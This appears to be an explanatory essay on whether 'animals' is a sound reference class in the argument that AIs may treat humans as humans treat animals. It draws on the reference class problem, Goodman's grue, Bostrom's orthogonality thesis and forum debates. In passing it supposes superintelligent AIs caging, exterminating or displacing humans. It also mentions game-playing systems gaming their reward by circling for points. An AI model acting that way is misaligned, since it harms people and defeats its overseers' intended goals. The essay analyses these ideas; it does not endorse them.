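# The choice of reference class in arguments that AIs should extend moral concern

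## The argument about animals and AI, and the objection to it

Some people argue that humans should treat animals well because powerful artificial intelligence (AI) may one day treat humans as humans now treat animals. The argument connects animal ethics, which concerns what people owe to animals such as pigs, hens and laboratory mice, with AI safety, which partly concerns what will happen to people if machines become far more capable than humans. Both fields involve a worry about power, because farm animals cannot resist what humans decide to do with them, and humans might one day be just as helpless before an AI.

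The main objection concerns the use of "animals" as the reference class. Humans eat pigs and cabbages, throw away washing machines that would cost too much to repair, look after their children, and get on with most of their neighbours. An AI that modelled its behaviour on all this conduct could group the beings and things humans deal with in many ways, and only some of those groupings would put humans in the same position as pigs. Critics say that the argument relies on the grouping that suits vegetarians, with no reason given to think an AI would use it too.

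Advocates still use the argument. On 1 October 2026 Lindsey Soffes restated it in *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, an article for the American animal advocacy group Rise for Animals. She wrote that people fear a smarter and more powerful entity will treat them exactly as they treat the animals they have judged less intelligent and less important. A summary attached to the article adds that AI is learning from how humans treat animals and could later apply the same logic to humans. A related idea appears in an academic paper, *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025), which proposes the moral inequality between humans and animals as a model for judging the risks of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The paper suggests that such an AI might arrange the lives of simpler agents, including biological ones, much as humans design farms,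 pet-care routines and experiments around animals.

Some comparisons between humans and animals sound like this argument but make a different point. In a podcast interview reported in Plant Based News' *Artificial Intelligence*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that "In 10 years, we could be the cows". He meant that humans may understand a financial system created by AIs as little as a cow understands the bond market that may bankrupt her owner and send her to slaughter. His warning would apply however humans treated cows, so it gives no reason to treat cows better.

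### The argument in steps

A short version of the argument appeared in a comment on a 2013 internet forum post about advertising vegetarianism. The post estimated that sparing animals one year of suffering on a factory farm through such advertising costs between two cents and 66 dollars. The commenter added that, in the long term, AIs may well do to humans whatever humans do to animals.

The commenter imagined two ways this could go wrong. AIs might keep humans in cramped cages for amusement, on the ground that the welfare of AIs counts for much more. Or they might exterminate humans out of compassion, to end human suffering, and replace them with happier AIs. The second possibility is uncomfortable for animal advocates who think that farm animals lead such bad lives that it would be better if they had never existed, because an AI could make the same judgement about humans.

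Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans confine and kill other animals in large numbers, mostly for ends that they could meet in other ways.
2. AIs may one day have as much power over humans as humans now have over other animals.
3. How those AIs treat humans will depend, at least in part, on how humans have treated the members of some class of beings.
4. **That class is "other animals".** (The objection attacks this premise.)
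5. AIs that treated humans as humans now treat other animals would do humans great harm.
6. Therefore humans have a reason, for their own sake, to treat other animals better.

The one-line version combines premises 3 and 4, which hides how much the argument depends on premise 4. Someone can accept that AIs will take lessons from human conduct and still think that an AI might learn a great deal from how humans treat one another and nothing from how they treat chickens.

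### Four terms

A reference class is a group of cases used to infer something about one of its members. For example, a car insurer sets a nineteen-year-old applicant's premium by looking at the claims of other drivers under twenty-five. The applicant might object that she also drives less than two thousand miles a year, and that people who drive so little make fewer claims. Both groupings describe her correctly but lead to different premiums, so the insurer needs a reason for choosing one over the other.

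The word "gerrymander" dates from 1812, when Governor Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts signed a law that redrew the state's senate districts to favour his own party. One district looked like a salamander, and a Boston newspaper combined that word with the governor's name. Politicians who gerrymander start from the result they want and draw boundaries that produce it. A reference class can have the same fault, when someone draws its boundary to give the conclusion they want and has no independent reason for drawing it there. A café that advertises itself as the top-rated independent coffee shop on the north side of Mill Street may be telling the truth, but customers learn very little about its coffee from the claim.

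Moral concern means giving weight to a being's interests for that being's own sake. A person shows moral concern for a dog if they refrain from kicking it because the kick would hurt it, but not if they refrain only because the owner is watching. People also protect landscapes and works of art, but *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) finds it plausible that these, having no interests of their own, matter in a different way from humans and animals.

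Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. A cat that steps on a hot stove feels pain, while a smoke alarm detects smoke but, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing. Some people use the word more loosely, for the capacity to have any sensations. The narrower sense bears most directly on ethics, since a being for which nothing ever feels good or bad has no obvious stake in how others treat it.

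### How the objection developed

The objection developed in the same comment thread, in an exchange between a critic and a defender of the argument. The critic asked why, if AIs will do to humans whatever humans do to animals, they won't also do whatever humans do to plants, or to machines with no intelligence, such as washing machines. Humans pull up carrots and scrap old appliances without hesitation. To exclude these cases, the critic said, the argument needs a missing premise that the relation between AIs and humans resembles the relation between humans and animals in some relevant respect, and that the relation between humans and plants or washing machines lacks this respect.

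The critic thought that anyone who could supply this premise would already have a complete case for vegetarianism without bringing in AI. The critic also questioned premise 3, asking why human conduct should constrain an AI at all. The critic thought AIs were more likely to act towards humans for their own reasons, whatever humans had done to anyone else.

The defender answered the doubt about premise 3 but not the objection about washing machines. The defender conceded that a supremely intelligent AI might go its own way, but argued that the treatment of animals could matter with an AI only an order of magnitude more intelligent than humans. If an AI learns anything about morality from humans in general, or from its programmers in particular, the defender thought those people would be wise to be vegan, on the principle of "better safe than sorry". This is a reasonable defence of premise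 3 as a precaution, if not as a forecast, but it does not support premise 4. A vegan programmer still eats lentils and replaces her laptop every few years, and the defender had not explained why an AI would draw its moral lesson from the food she avoids rather than from the laptop.

The critic called "other animals" a gerrymandered reference class and asked why an AI would focus on how humans treat animals in particular. The AI might just as well look at how humans treat all biological entities, multicellular beings, or anyone capable of mathematics, the critic said.

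A class can be accurate as a description and still be a poor basis for inference. The charge can therefore hold even though "animal" is an established biological category, pigs, hens and salmon belong to it, and humans do to them what premise 1 describes. Suppose a landlord notices that every tenant whose surname begins with M has paid the rent on time, and concludes that a new applicant called Murray will too. The landlord's records are correct, but they don't support the prediction, because nothing connects the first letter of a surname with paying rent. Tenants with steady jobs would have been a better class, because having a steady job helps to explain why someone pays on time.

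Biologists put pigs, salmon and humans in one kingdom because of their descent and cell structure, which have no evident connection with how an AI will treat anyone. To support an inference, the boundary of a reference class needs a reason that bears on what is being inferred. The pig in the slaughterhouse is an animal, but it is also multicellular, sentient, weaker than the people around it and unable to do algebra. The record of what humans did to it is the same under all these descriptions, so the record gives no basis for choosing the one that an AI would carry over to its own dealings with humans.

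The defender then defended the boundary on the grounds that other animals are sentient and can feel pain, while other multicellular beings generally cannot. This was the defender's best argument, because the capacity for pain has a moral significance that membership of a biological kingdom lacks. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* sets out the simple argument behind it, which is that conscious suffering is against the interests of beings that can experience it, and that people owe it to such beings to reduce their suffering where they can. The paper notes that philosophers sometimes describe the resulting view, that sentience is enough for moral standing, as orthodoxy.

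The move also changes the class. "Beings that feel pain" and "other animals" overlap a great deal, but a sponge is an animal and has no nervous system, and if anyone ever built a machine that could suffer, it would feel pain without being an animal. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), a paper on how a sentient superintelligence might regard people, reports that the debate originally concentrated on mammals such as dogs, apes and pigs. The range of animals considered potentially sentient then widened to other vertebrates, and later to invertebrates such as octopuses and their relatives and the arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs. Since octopuses would have qualified from the start if being an animal were enough, this history is some evidence that people who extend concern to animals have cared more about sentience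 than about whether something is an animal.

The defender had replaced a weak class, other animals, with a stronger one, beings that feel pain, without saying so. The critic replied that this explained one arbitrary category by placing it inside another. On this view, an AI that cares how humans treat beings that feel pain needs explaining as much as an AI that cares how humans treat other animals. The critic asked why the class should not instead be all beings that can learn mathematics, all beings at least as smart as humans, all beings at least a third as smart, all mammals, all machines, or all lesser AIs.

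"Arbitrary" is too strong if it means that no class has a better moral claim than any other. Being hurt is bad for a being that can feel it, and there is no comparable reason to draw the line at a third of human intelligence. But the critic was asking what an AI would care about. A good moral reason for a boundary is evidence of how an AI will behave only if something makes the AI respond to that reason, and the defender had not said what would.

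The machines on the critic's list deserve more attention than they got. Another commenter joked about them, asking whether everyone had been nice to their smartphones that day and whether anyone had ever let a Tamagotchi die (a toy with a virtual pet that dies if neglected). But an AI is itself a machine. If it judged humans by how they treat beings like itself, it would more naturally look at discarded software than at pig farms, and a vegan who had stopped using several old phones would have no advantage over a butcher.

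### The demand for an exact limit

The defender replied that perhaps an AI should care about all the other classes listed. Being vegan, the defender said, covers every one except machines and AIs, which arguably deserve some moral weight too. The critic answered that this did not explain why the AI would have "that exact limit". Naming a larger class that includes the first one does not explain this, because the larger class has a different limit.

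A doorman who turns away everyone under twenty-one faces the same demand if a customer asks him why the cutoff is twenty-one. He might reply that everyone under twenty-one is also under thirty. That is true, but it doesn't answer her question, since a rule against people under thirty would turn away many people he lets in. Similarly, the class of other animals contains all the other mammals, but this doesn't explain why an AI would stop at animals, at mammals, or anywhere else.

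The defender's reply therefore fails as an explanation, but it makes more sense as practical advice. Someone who does not know where an AI will draw its line can try to behave well towards every class the AI might choose. For example, a person who harms no animals also harms no mammals and no mathematicians, since humans are animals.

The defender did not mention that the advice to be vegan works only if the AI's reference class is "animals" or something narrower. The critic had earlier named two broader classes, "other biological entities" and "other multicellular beings", and both include the plants that vegans eat. An AI that drew its line around either class would find vegans guilty along with everyone else.

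For many of the smaller reference classes, veganism is unnecessary. Suppose the AI cares only about how humans treat beings that can do mathematics. Pigs cannot, so the AI would not care whether humans eat them. Giving up meat makes a difference only if the AI's class includes at least some of the animals that people eat and excludes the plants they would eat instead. The class of beings that feel pain meets this condition if plants feel none. So does the class of mammals, although a person could then satisfy the AI by giving up beef and pork while still eating chicken.

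The critic's demand is stricter than it needs to be, because the defender does not have to derive one exact limit. It would be enough to show that an AI's limit is likely to fall within the range where human treatment of farm animals counts and human treatment of plants does not. The exact limit would still determine which animals matter, but the general case for treating animals better could hold without it.

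The defender did not meet even this more modest demand. Towards the end of the exchange, the defender pointed out that infants and people in comas cannot do mathematics either, and preferred a world in which AIs and their designers care about beings that suffer, whether or not those beings are clever. The critic replied that designers with that much control could simply program an AI to care about humans. The defender conceded that fear of AIs would not be the main reason for sparing animals anyway. By then the defender had given a reason for humans to care about pain, and a hope that AIs would care about it too, but no reason to expect that an AI deciding for itself which beings to care about would decide by whether they feel pain.

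## Decide which claim is being made

An advocate who warns that AIs may treat humans as humans treat animals could be predicting what AIs will do, telling their builders what to aim for, or appealing to fairness. Whether "animals" is a good reference class depends on which she means. People who use the argument tend to conflate five claims, each of which places different requirements on the reference class.

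| Claim | What it asserts | What it needs from its class |
|---|---|---|
| Moral claim | AIs ought to extend concern to the members of a class | A moral reason for drawing the boundary there |
| Inheritance claim | AIs will take over the boundaries of concern that humans show in their conduct, or that their makers hold | A route by which AIs learn the boundary |
| Pattern claim | AIs will treat humans as humans treat animals, because the two relations are alike | A likeness that governs how the stronger party treats the weaker |
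| Reciprocity claim | An agent has reason to treat weaker beings as it hopes stronger ones will treat it | A link between the choices of the two agents |
| Design claim | Builders should train AIs to care about a particular class | A target that training can feasibly hit |

A class can meet one of these needs but not the others. "Beings that feel pain" gives the moral claim a good reason, but trainers would struggle to label examples with it because nobody is sure whether a shrimp feels pain. "Vertebrates" is easier to apply but is a worse moral boundary because it excludes octopuses. A class might also suit the inheritance claim without having any merit. If most of the text an AI learns from describes dogs as friends and pigs as food, the AI may pick up a boundary between dogs and pigs that few philosophers would defend.

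### Sorting the sentences

The original exchange began with a pattern claim, that AIs may well do to humans whatever humans do to animals. This claim doesn't mention learning, and it could be true of an AI that knew nothing about farms, if strong agents generally confine weaker ones that are useful to them. The advice that programmers should be vegan, in case an AI learns its morality from them, is an inheritance claim. So is the summary of Lindsey Soffes's article, in which AI also learns from human conduct. The defender's hope that AIs would believe that suffering beings matter, whether or not they are clever, expresses the moral claim. The further hope that designers would agree is close to the design claim.

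Nobody in the exchange explicitly made the reciprocity claim, although many readers will infer it because the argument resembles the Golden Rule. The defender came closest by remarking that better treatment of animals would go with better outcomes for people. But the same correlation would appear if an AI had just learned from humans how to treat others, so the remark fits the inheritance claim equally well.

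The defender also switched from one claim to another. When the critic asked why the AI doesn't care about some other class instead, the defender's reply began "Perhaps it should", which answered a question about what an AI would do with a claim about what it ought to do. A woman makes the same mistake if she expects the 8.15 train to stop in her village because many elderly people live there. Their living there may be a good reason for the train to stop, but she needs to check the timetable to find out whether it does.

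### The deletion test

One way to find out how much the AI contributes is to remove every premise that mentions AI and see whether the conclusion still follows. In the six-step version of the argument, this leaves only the first premise, about what humans do to animals. If we add that animals feel pain and that pain matters, humans have a good reason to treat animals better. But humans no longer have a reason to do so "for their own sake", as in the original conclusion, because none of the remaining premises gives them anything to gain.

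The critic made much the same point by calling the AI part "an insubstantial gloss" on a case for vegetarianism. This is right about the moral claim. If someone wants a stronger being to spare her because she can suffer, her reason also protects pigs, and she could discover this by imagining giants instead of AIs. Reversing the roles may help her notice it, which is of some use to a campaigner, but the reasoning would be just as good if nobody ever built an AI.

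The charge is weaker against the claims about what AIs will do. If a doctor tells a man to stop smoking and his insurer then raises its premiums for smokers, the medical reason is still sound, but he now has a second reason, which may persuade him where the first did not. Similarly, someone who doesn't care about pigs might stop eating bacon because he fears what AIs will do.

This motive has two weaknesses. First, the advocate's forecast is disputed, whereas the smoker can look up his premium. Second, self-interested people look for the cheapest protection. If AIs learn from records of human conduct, people could keep slaughterhouse footage out of the training data, which wouldn't help the pigs but would cost far less than closing the slaughterhouses.

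AI can also give people who already care about animals a way to affect animals that do not exist yet. Anima International, an animal advocacy organisation, expects that superintelligent AIs will probably end up making decisions such as whether to intervene in nature to reduce suffering. It thinks that shaping AIs' values before humans hand over control could be the last chance to influence the welfare of future animals. This argument depends on AI, but it is an argument for training AIs well. It supports vegetarianism only if eating fewer animals somehow changes that training.

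### From what an AI ought to do to what it will do

Suppose the moral claim is sound, and AIs ought to care about every being that feels pain. The prediction that they will care also requires them to recognise the reason to care and act on it. Recognising a reason doesn't guarantee acting on it. For example, some drivers drive after drinking even though they know they shouldn't.

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) makes the best-known case against assuming that intelligence will supply these steps. Its orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. His examples of possible final goals include counting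 the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever. Greater intelligence would help a sand-counting agent count more efficiently, but would not by itself change its goal.

The thesis allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a clever mind that wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay clever for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, not how likely a kind or a cruel superintelligence is, so it can't show that AIs will ignore pain. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence whatever goal one likes would be easy. But if the thesis is right, an advocate needs a further premise to get from "pain matters" to "a very clever AI will care about pain."

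Bostrom thinks people could predict a superintelligence's behaviour in at least three ways. They might know what goal its designers succeeded in giving it. If it was copied from a human brain, they might know that person's motives, which the copy could keep. Or they might work out what would be useful for almost any goal, such as surviving long enough to achieve it.

Predicting an AI's behavior from its designers' goal fits the design claim. Predicting it from a copied brain fits a narrow version of the inheritance claim, in which the AI takes after one person rather than the written record of millions. Predicting it from the means useful for its goals does not depend on how humans have treated any class. For example, an AI that needed the land under a city might clear the city whether or not its residents had treated pigs well.

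### The view that intelligence leads to ethics

Some writers think intelligence would supply the missing premise. Moral realism is the view that there are facts about right and wrong that do not depend on what anyone thinks. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that if there are such facts, more intelligent agents will tend to know more of them, as they do with other facts, and their moral beliefs will then constrain their final goals. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds the condition that the AI must be a genuine moral agent, and argues that such an AI would align itself with objective values whatever its designers wanted.

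The disagreement is over whether moral knowledge would motivate a superintelligence, not really over whether it would have that knowledge. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), already accepted that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that a superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers without caring what they recommended. If it wants only paperclips, changing that goal would probably mean fewer paperclips, so it has no motive to change. In his own summary of the article, Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win and has a reason to keep wanting it, because if he stopped he might join the other side.

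A possible reply appeals to the strong form of moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. Combined with moral realism and the assumption that people can know moral facts, this seems to guarantee that a superintelligence would be moral. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

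Dung answers that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but everyone would still be dead. This seems to me a complete answer to anyone who relies on internalism for safety, but it assumes that the machine already has its goal.

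In *Ethical Machines* (1982), the statistician I. J. Good imagined giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, along with discussions of ethics, so that it could work out consistent general theories. If the people whose judgements it learned from saw nothing wrong with battery cages, its theories might well leave out hens, unless it took into account that the same people condemned cruelty to dogs.

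In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen relies less on human verdicts. He argues that nobody could program a complicated goal in full. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a world with no paper left to clip. So the machine has to learn its final goal. But learning needs a standard of correctness, and any such standard seems to be the machine's real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The machine adjusts its beliefs and its possible goals until they fit together, and any of them can be revised.

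Coherence has to extend over time, so a coherent agent cooperates with its future selves. Petersen borrows the example of Hortense, who fails to do this because she does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her there.

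Because software is easy to copy, a machine would find no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants. It would also find no sharp line between its earlier versions and the humans who designed it. It would therefore try to fit its goal to theirs, and they presumably wanted useful paperclips. There is likewise no sharp line between their goals and other people's, and Petersen thinks that seeking coherence among all creatures' goals plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

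Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical in this way, since so many steps have to hold. He also makes an exception for machines with goals simple enough to specify without learning. The last step is the doubtful one for anyone worried about pigs, because he argues that the machine would see no sharp line between its designers' goals and those of other humans, then extends this to "all creatures" without a separate argument. His final class is also defined by having goals, and beings that have goals need not be the same as beings that feel pain.

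The footballer doesn't refute Petersen, because the footballer already supports a team and Petersen's machine is still choosing its goals. Dung's account of how developers train current systems is a better objection. In reinforcement learning, developers typically choose a rule that scores behaviour, and the system learns to score well. The rule doesn't come from the system's reasoning, and it can be silly. Game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going in circles instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether as wide a variety of rules could also produce an AI that handles many complex tasks in the real world. If only a few could, intelligence might constrain goals.

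*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a fair point about organisms, but it doesn't favour concern for others, since the values that shape a fox's intelligence lead it to kill hens.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is hopeful but uncertain. He gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He does not think it obvious that superintelligence would bring this ability by default, partly because careful reasoning from wrong starting points may only make the errors consistent. Anima International is more doubtful, noting that many highly intelligent people who believe deeply in fairness and compassion give animals almost no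 moral weight. This is some evidence against relying on intelligence alone, but it is a weak guide to AIs, which do not eat meat and so have no such habit to justify.

Even if the optimists are right and an AI would find sound ethics and follow it, the advocate does not get the self-interested argument she wanted. Such an AI would give weight to human suffering whatever humans had done to pigs. It might close pig farms, or even punish humans harshly if sound ethics called for that. But it would have no reason to farm humans in cages just because humans had done the same to pigs.

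## List the rival classes that fit the same cases

After deciding which claim to make, an advocate still has to choose the class it is about. Philosophers have studied this general problem since the nineteenth century, often with examples about illness or gemstones.

### The reference class problem

John Venn, the English logician best known for his diagrams, gave an early example in *The Logic of Chance*. John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, wonders whether to live in Madeira for his health. Suppose that living there harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, and Smith belongs to both classes, so he has a reason to stay at home and a reason to go.

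The reference class problem arises because any person or event belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The outcome in question may be common in some of them and rare in others, and the figures alone don't show which class to use.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, this might be English people with consumption who have lived in Madeira. But if there have been only four such people, he can learn very little from their fates. He may also belong to two narrow classes that overlap, such as English consumptives and consumptives over fifty, with different statistics for each. He could combine them and keep narrowing, but eventually the class would contain only Smith, whose outcome isn't known yet.

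Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argued that the problem affects the other main interpretations of probability as well as the one that defines it as a frequency. These include the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on his argument and locates the real difficulty in knowing which objective considerations should constrain people's degrees of belief. An advocate therefore can't avoid the problem by saying that her forecast about AI only expresses how confident she feels, since a critic can ask why she feels confident.

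Reichenbach's advice doesn't help her much either. The narrowest class containing her case, "humans in the power of a superintelligent AI", has no past members, so she has to use a broader class, and she has many to choose from.

### Green and grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the problem also affects generalisations. He invented the word "grue", which is defined using a future date, such as the start of 2040. An object is grue if someone examines it before then and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue.

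Every emerald examined so far has been green. Every one has also been grue, which means green if first examined before 2040 and blue otherwise. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations conflict about an emerald first dug up in 2041, which will be green according to the first and blue according to the second.

Nobody expects a blue emerald, and Goodman asked what justifies this when past observations fit both descriptions. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* concludes that a generalisation does not always gain support from its instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives a more ordinary example. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some evidence that all copper does, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no evidence that the other men are.

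The records of pig farming also fit more than one generalisation. One is that strong agents confine any weaker beings that are useful to them. Another is that they confine useful weaker beings, but only those that cannot do mathematics. Both imply that the next pig will be confined, but the first implies that a stronger AI would confine a human accountant who is useful to it, and the second implies that it would not.

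More evidence can help here, whereas examining more emeralds before 2040 could not distinguish green from grue. Parents do not usually cage their children, however useful, which counts against the first generalisation. Slave owners confined people who could do mathematics, which counts against the second. An advocate who looks beyond farms can therefore rule out some rival classes, but evidence about human behaviour still leaves open whether AIs would behave similarly.

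### Ways of ranking classes

Since people do manage to predict things, some classes must be better than others. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling which.

One test is whether the class is a natural kind, a grouping that reflects how the world is and not just what people find convenient. Chemical elements are the standard example. A jeweller who finds the melting point of one sample of pure gold can expect the next sample to melt at the same temperature. Grue things have no such common nature, so the test excludes them. But too many other classes pass it. Animals, vertebrates and mammals are all arguably natural kinds, and a pig belongs to all three.

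A second test is simplicity. "Green" seems simpler than "grue" because the definition of grue mentions a date. Goodman replied with the word "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before 2040 and to green things not examined by then. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need a date to define green, as grue if examined before 2040 and bleen otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the two vocabularies are symmetrical, so we can't tell from the form of the definitions which words are fit for prediction. This matters for forecasts about AI because an AI's internal concepts may not match English words, so a class that takes a paragraph to define in English might be simple for the AI.

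Goodman's own test was entrenchment. People have made many predictions using the word "green" and hardly any using "grue", so he thought we should prefer "green" when the two conflict. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this does not solve the riddle. Entrenchment also helps the advocate less than she might expect, because the well-entrenched word "animal" usually leaves out humans in everyday English. For example, a "No animals" sign in a restaurant doesn't apply to the customers. An AI that adopted the everyday meaning would have a class that includes pigs but not the people who fear being treated like them.

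Causal relevance is a better test. It favours classes whose members share something that helps cause the outcome. Smith should ask how the climate of Madeira affects diseased lungs, and whether being English changes that effect. *The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve the reference class problem partly by using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach to causality, which gives mathematical rules for reasoning about causes and probabilities.

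Farmers keep pigs because pigs gain weight quickly, breed in captivity, taste good to many people and can't stop the farmer. Badgers are animals too, but hardly anyone farms them. The causal test therefore favours a class such as "beings that are profitable to confine and unable to prevent it" over "animals". This class is more informative, and it makes the comparison with AI depend on whether humans would be worth confining. But it explains what farmers do, so to apply it to AIs the advocate first needs to know what would lead an AI to confine someone, which is a large part of what she was trying to predict.

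Statistics can sometimes replace causal knowledge. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem is less serious for someone making predictions about many individuals at once, though purely statistical tools can't solve it for a single individual. A car insurer with a million customers can try different groupings and keep the ones that predict claims well. Someone forecasting how the first superintelligent AI will treat humans has no earlier cases to test groupings on.

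### Which beings belong to which class

Listing each class's members shows which cases would help decide between the classes. In this table, "the judge" is a superintelligent AI deciding how to treat the others.

| | Animal | Feels pain | Can do mathematics | Multicellular | Weaker than the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infant | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Yes |
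| Pig | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bee | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Tree | No | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Washing machine | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Language model | No | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Video-game character | No | Disputed | No | No | Yes |

"Disputed" covers very different degrees of doubt. Many scientists take the possibility of pain in bees seriously, while only a few argue that trees might feel pain. The entry for bees and mathematics is "disputed" because researchers trained honeybees to choose the right answer when adding or subtracting one, but other scientists doubted that the bees were calculating.

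The pig belongs to four of the five classes, so the advocate learns more from beings that belong to one class but not another. For example, a tree is multicellular but is not an animal, and an infant feels pain but cannot do mathematics. If an AI protected trees as carefully as it protected pigs, this would be evidence that its class was not "animals".

The last column contains only "yes" because everything in the table, including the washing machine, is weak compared with a superintelligence. "Weaker beings" sounds like a natural class for an argument about power, but anyone who wants it to mean "weaker beings that can be harmed" has to add the condition about harm and defend it.

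Adult humans belong to every class in the table, so an AI that cared about all the members of any one class would care about adult humans. But the worry behind the argument is that an AI might copy how humans treat the other members of a class, and that treatment depends heavily on which class is chosen. With "beings that can do mathematics", the AI would mostly be copying how humans treat one another, whereas with "animals" it would find that humans treat some members with great kindness and send others to slaughterhouses.

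### Farm animals, pets and protected species

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome within a reference class. Suppose someone wants to estimate how likely humans are to farm a weaker being. Rough figures are enough to show how much the estimate depends on the class.

Roughly 28 billion farmed birds and 5 billion farmed mammals are alive at any one time, according to livestock counts from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. People keep about a billion pet dogs and cats. Around 7 billion wild birds breed in the United States and Canada, and it is illegal to kill most of them without a permit. There are about 2 billion children under fifteen.

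| Class | Members counted | Share on farms |
|---|---|---|
| Farm animals and pets | 34 billion | 97% |
| Farm animals, pets and protected birds | 41 billion | 80% |
| Farm animals, pets, protected birds and children | 43 billion | 77% |
| Farm mammals, pets and children | 8 billion | 63% |
| Children | 2 billion | 0% |

The classes in this table are not equally good. "Farm animals and pets" gives the most alarming figure, but membership depends on what people use the animals for. Leaving out everything that humans neither farm nor keep as pets makes a high figure almost certain. A class of pets and protected birds would have the same flaw and give 0%. "Children" is a rough stand-in for weaker beings that people can teach mathematics. The counts leave out farmed fish because estimates of their number vary widely, but there are certainly billions, and adding them would raise the first three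 percentages.

Counting species instead of individuals gives a different result again. Farmers raise about forty species of land animal as livestock, while CITES, a treaty that restricts international trade in threatened wildlife, covers about 6,600 animal species. Livestock make up less than 1% of the species in the two groups combined. But the treaty also covers about 34,000 plant species, so using its list to measure human kindness would imply that humans are kinder to plants than to animals.

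Counting individuals makes more sense than counting species for judging how much harm humans do, because only individuals can suffer. But someone predicting what an AI will learn also has to consider what the AI would count. It might not count anything, and might learn more from a few thousand books about dogs than from billions of hens that nobody has written about.

The literal class "animals" includes insects, and one common estimate is that about ten quintillion of them (a one followed by nineteen zeros) are alive at any time. Farmed birds and mammals would then make up about three in every billion animals, and humans would typically never notice a given animal. An AI that treated humans this way would not keep them in cages, but it might still do them serious harm, much as builders destroy ants' nests without meaning to.

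### When each side picks its own class

People who want different answers can argue about examples like these for a long time. Suppose a vegetarian tells her brother that AIs will treat humans as humans treat battery hens. He replies that his spaniel sleeps on his bed and has had two expensive operations. She mentions racing greyhounds whose owners abandon them when they stop winning, and he mentions the international ban on commercial whaling. All four examples are real, but neither sibling has any more reason than before to accept the other's forecast.

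Some people on internet forums call this "reference class tennis". A reference class is appealing because it lets people who distrust each other's reasoning defer to the historical record. If they disagree about which part of the record to use, they have to go back to their own reasoning to choose.

It usually helps to stop trading examples and ask what explains them. The brother pays for his spaniel's operations because he is fond of her, and the battery farmer keeps hens in cages because cages make eggs cheaper. The brother and sister could then discuss whether an AI would be fond of humans or would gain anything by confining them. They might still disagree, but about AIs. They could also agree on a class before looking up any figures, so that neither could choose it for the answer it gives.

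### Video-game characters and the AI wager

A more extreme rival class came up in comments on a forum post arguing that humans can have an acceptable future alongside far more capable beings only if those beings protect the powerless. One commenter objected that nobody knows where future AIs will draw the line. The AIs might conclude that it is all right to kill a lot of humans because humans kill a lot of video-game characters.

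The commenter admitted that this sounds ludicrous, because some people think killing animals is wrong but nobody thinks the same about video-game characters. This is nearly true, but Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, is an exception. In an interview reposted in Hot Air's *This guy thinks killing video game characters is immoral* (2014), he said that whether killing a character is wrong depends on how sophisticated it is. He thinks a Goomba, the small enemy that walks back and forth in *Super Mario Bros.*, matters to an almost infinitesimal degree, because it has no obvious goals that its death would frustrate and doesn't try to avoid dying. He contrasted it with a slightly more complex character that plans how to avoid being shot.

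The objection doesn't depend on whether Tomasik is right. If humans will be safe only when their own moral concern is broad enough, they need to know how broad it has to be. Even vegans, who extend concern to animals, may not extend it to the soldiers they shoot in video games.

The poster replied that the commenter had misunderstood the threat. The AI would have the values of the powerful people who controlled it, rather than examine people's moral records and reward the good ones, and most people, the poster argued, see little wrong with tormenting beings that can't fight back. In this report's terms, this is an inheritance claim. The poster did concede that future video-game characters might also deserve concern if someone had enough computing power to create them in detail.

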